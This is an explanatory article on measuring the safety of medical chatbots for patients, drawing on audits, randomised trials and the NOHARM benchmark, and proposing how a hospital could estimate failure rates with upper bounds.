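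In the BMJ Open audit, by contrast, the researchers wrote prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*. They tested free chatbots in February 2025 on cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, and collected 250 answers. They counted an answer as problematic if following it without professional guidance could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

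Two experts in each field rated the answers, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*. The counts in this table follow from the published totals if half of the 250 answers were responses to open prompts.

| Prompt | Not problematic | Somewhat problematic | Highly problematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 51 | 34 | 40 (32%) |
| Closed | 75 | 41 | 9 (7%) |

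Overall, 19.6% of answers were highly problematic, but this rate depends on the mix of prompts. With the same chatbots and experts, it would have been about 30% if nine in ten prompts had been open, and about 10% if only one in ten had been.

Patients might get problematic answers more often than the audit did because their questions are probably more open, or less often because most people aren't trying to provoke a bad answer. The researchers acknowledge that their approach may have overstated the rate. The rate also varied by subject, with the chatbots doing best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, where many false claims are stated confidently online.

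Studies of ordinary questions have had better results, though not always by much. A Penn State study of 212 everyday queries found an accuracy of about 76%. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues tested now-outdated versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama on questions from patients seeking advice. Depending on the model, 21.6% to 43.2% of the answers were problematic and 5% to 13% were unsafe.

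We can't subtract one study's percentage from another's to find out how much the trick questions mattered, because "accurate", "problematic" and "unsafe" have different definitions. An accurate answer that omits a warning might pass in one study and fail in another. But the unsafe rates do show that a chatbot could get a clean result by chance. One that gives an unsafe answer one time in 20 has a 36% chance of getting through 20 independent questions without one.

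### What people do with the answers

An answer can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios as if they were the patient. They had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ for help. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

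The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models are outdated. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

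The models did very well alone, but participants who used them were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, whose odds of doing so were 1.76 times as high. When choosing what to do, the models alone were right 56.3% of the time on average, while participants using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

The table shows that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out something the model needed. A doctor would have asked about it, but the models often didn't. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, many participants didn't include it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them correct, and participants were hardly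 better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The model's answers also varied with small changes in the wording of participants' messages. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. A clinician who rated only the first answer would have had no reason to mark it down.

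Tests without human participants didn't predict these problems. The models usually passed a set of MedQA exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% where participants using it scored under 20%. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing a patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. The simulated patients' scores for each scenario also had no relationship to the real participants' scores.

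The participants weren't ill and were paid a small amount to work from a written scenario. A person with a terrible headache might put more effort into the conversation or be in too much pain to type. Newer models may also be better at asking questions, so 34.5% isn't a reliable estimate of today's figure. Still, ratings of finished answers can't measure the gap between what a model can answer and what a person learns from it.

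Doctors lose information in a similar way. In the 2026 version of NOHARM, 101 physicians wrote plans for six cases each, some with help from GPT-5.4. The help improved their scores, but their plans left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. They would have scored even higher if they had adopted all of them.

### What happens to patients

The most direct evidence of safety would come from trials that follow patients, but these are rare. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, reviewed ten studies published up to March 2025. None was a randomised trial. Eight measured empathy, six clarity or information quality, four satisfaction or usefulness, and two trust. The reviewers were looking for studies of communication, so other studies may have measured health outcomes, but the review shows how easily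 a favourable literature can be built from ratings alone.

One trial in Kenya measured both ratings and patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. About half used a patient record system with GPT-4o built in, and the rest used the same system without it. GPT-4o, which is now outdated, reviewed the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with suggestions. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

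Experts reviewed the records of 2,000 consultations. Those written with the model's help had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for the treatment plan.

The patients' health showed no such difference. Treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care and missed diagnoses, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the model as without it (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Failure was slightly more common with the model before adjustment and less common after it, presumably because the two groups had different mixes of clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the model and 401 in the other.

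The better ratings may still have reflected some benefit to patients. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Most primary care patients get better regardless of the quality of their notes. But a hospital that saw only the experts' ratings would have expected a much clearer improvement in health than the trial found.

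The evidence about rare harms is weaker still. With the model, 14 patients were hospitalised or died, compared with 17 without it. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the model might have prevented more than two-thirds of these events or nearly doubled them. Independent reviewers didn't attribute any of them to the model. The researchers call the assistance safe in the paper's abstract, but their discussion is the better guide. There they say that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and that the lack of a difference is not evidence of equal safety. They also say that detecting modest differences in such rare events might take more than 100,000 patients.

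The trial also shows why the safety of an answer depends on who receives it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Trained staff could ignore a bad alert, though they often ignored good ones too. They fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, and the experts considered 716 of their decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. A patient using a chatbot alone has no trained staff to screen out bad advice, so these results don't show how safe the same model would be for that patient.

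### When expert ratings are enough

Expert ratings are still useful because they are much quicker and cheaper than checking every claim by hand. A developer comparing five versions of a chatbot may be right to start with ratings and fact-check only the two rated highest.

Clinicians can also notice problems that a fact check would miss. An answer may contain only true statements but be about the wrong drug, ignore half of the question, or give an 85-year-old advice meant for an athlete.

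The best safety tests also depend on expert judgment. In NOHARM, physicians decided which actions were dangerous and which omissions mattered, because guidelines could not have settled every case. Their ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate. This worked because the researchers asked about the harm of one specific action and gave written definitions of severity. If they had asked the same doctors how helpful a whole answer was, the ratings would have been much less informative about harm.

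A helpfulness rating may be enough for some uses. If a chatbot explains what a platelet is or rewrites a clinic's directions in plain English, the worst likely outcome is confusion or minor inconvenience. A few clinicians or patients can judge whether such text is clear, and a hospital can correct mistakes as people report them. But it is hard to keep a chatbot to low-stakes questions, because someone who asks what platelets are may go on to ask whether he can take ibuprofen.

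### What a claim of safety needs

Before a hospital says its chatbot is safe for patients on blood thinners, it should decide what rate of harm it would accept and what alternative to compare the chatbot with. The alternative might be a phone line with a two-hour wait, a search engine or no advice at all.

It then needs a separate failure rate, with an upper bound, for each kind of problem. Here are invented results from 3,000 independent answers.

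| Failure | Answers | Rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a false statement | 90 | 3.0% | 3.6% |
| Leaves out an urgent warning | 30 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Could cause severe harm | 2 | 0.07% | 0.21% |

If the hospital had decided to accept no more than one severely harmful answer in 1,000, this chatbot would not yet qualify. Its observed rate is below that limit, but the upper bound is twice the limit. The hospital could test more answers, or fix the two failures and start again with new questions. Retesting on the old questions would only show that it had fixed those two failures.

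Severity grades need written definitions and a rule for disagreements. NOHARM counts an error as severe only if all three physicians say so, and otherwise moves it down a grade. This keeps one overly cautious physician from inflating the number of severe errors, and it suits a comparison of models. A hospital making a safety claim might instead investigate any answer that even one physician considers severe.

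The fact check should also be independent of the ratings. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* has part of the right design. Five reviewers assessed 300 answers about painful nerve damage from diabetes, with separate criteria for safety, accuracy and agreement with guidelines. They compared each answer with six points that the guidelines cover, which can reveal omissions. The reviewers agreed closely on safety (kappa 0.874). But the same reviewers applied all the criteria, so a hospital that copied them should have one group rate the answers and another check the facts.

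Results should be reported separately for each specialty and kind of question, because failure rates can differ as widely as they did between topics on MOOVE. This takes many cases. NOHARM has ten per specialty, and even if a model made no severe errors in ten independent cases, the upper bound on its severe error rate would be 26%. The hospital in the example is therefore better off limiting its claim to blood thinners than making one about medicine in general.

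The questions should include the vague, incomplete and mistaken messages that people send. NOHARM presents each case in several versions with minor details changed, which tests whether the advice stays the same when it should. The hospital should also have patients use the chatbot and then say what they would do next. For the man on warfarin, success means he stops the ibuprofen and calls someone about the bruises that day. Bean and colleagues recommend such tests before any public release, starting with scenarios and moving towards more realistic conditions.

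Some of the test questions should stay private. Wu and colleagues released 30% of their cases and built two systems to cheat, one with access to the published answers and one trained on them. Both were nearly perfect on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. The researchers found no sign of such cheating in the models they evaluated, but they could check only because they had kept most of the cases private.

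Testing also has to continue after release. Complaints won't be enough, since a patient who liked a wrong answer has no reason to complain. The hospital could have a pharmacist check a random sample of 300 answers a week, or 3,000 in ten weeks. If the developer replaces the model in week six, the count has to start again, because the earlier answers came from a model that patients no longer use.
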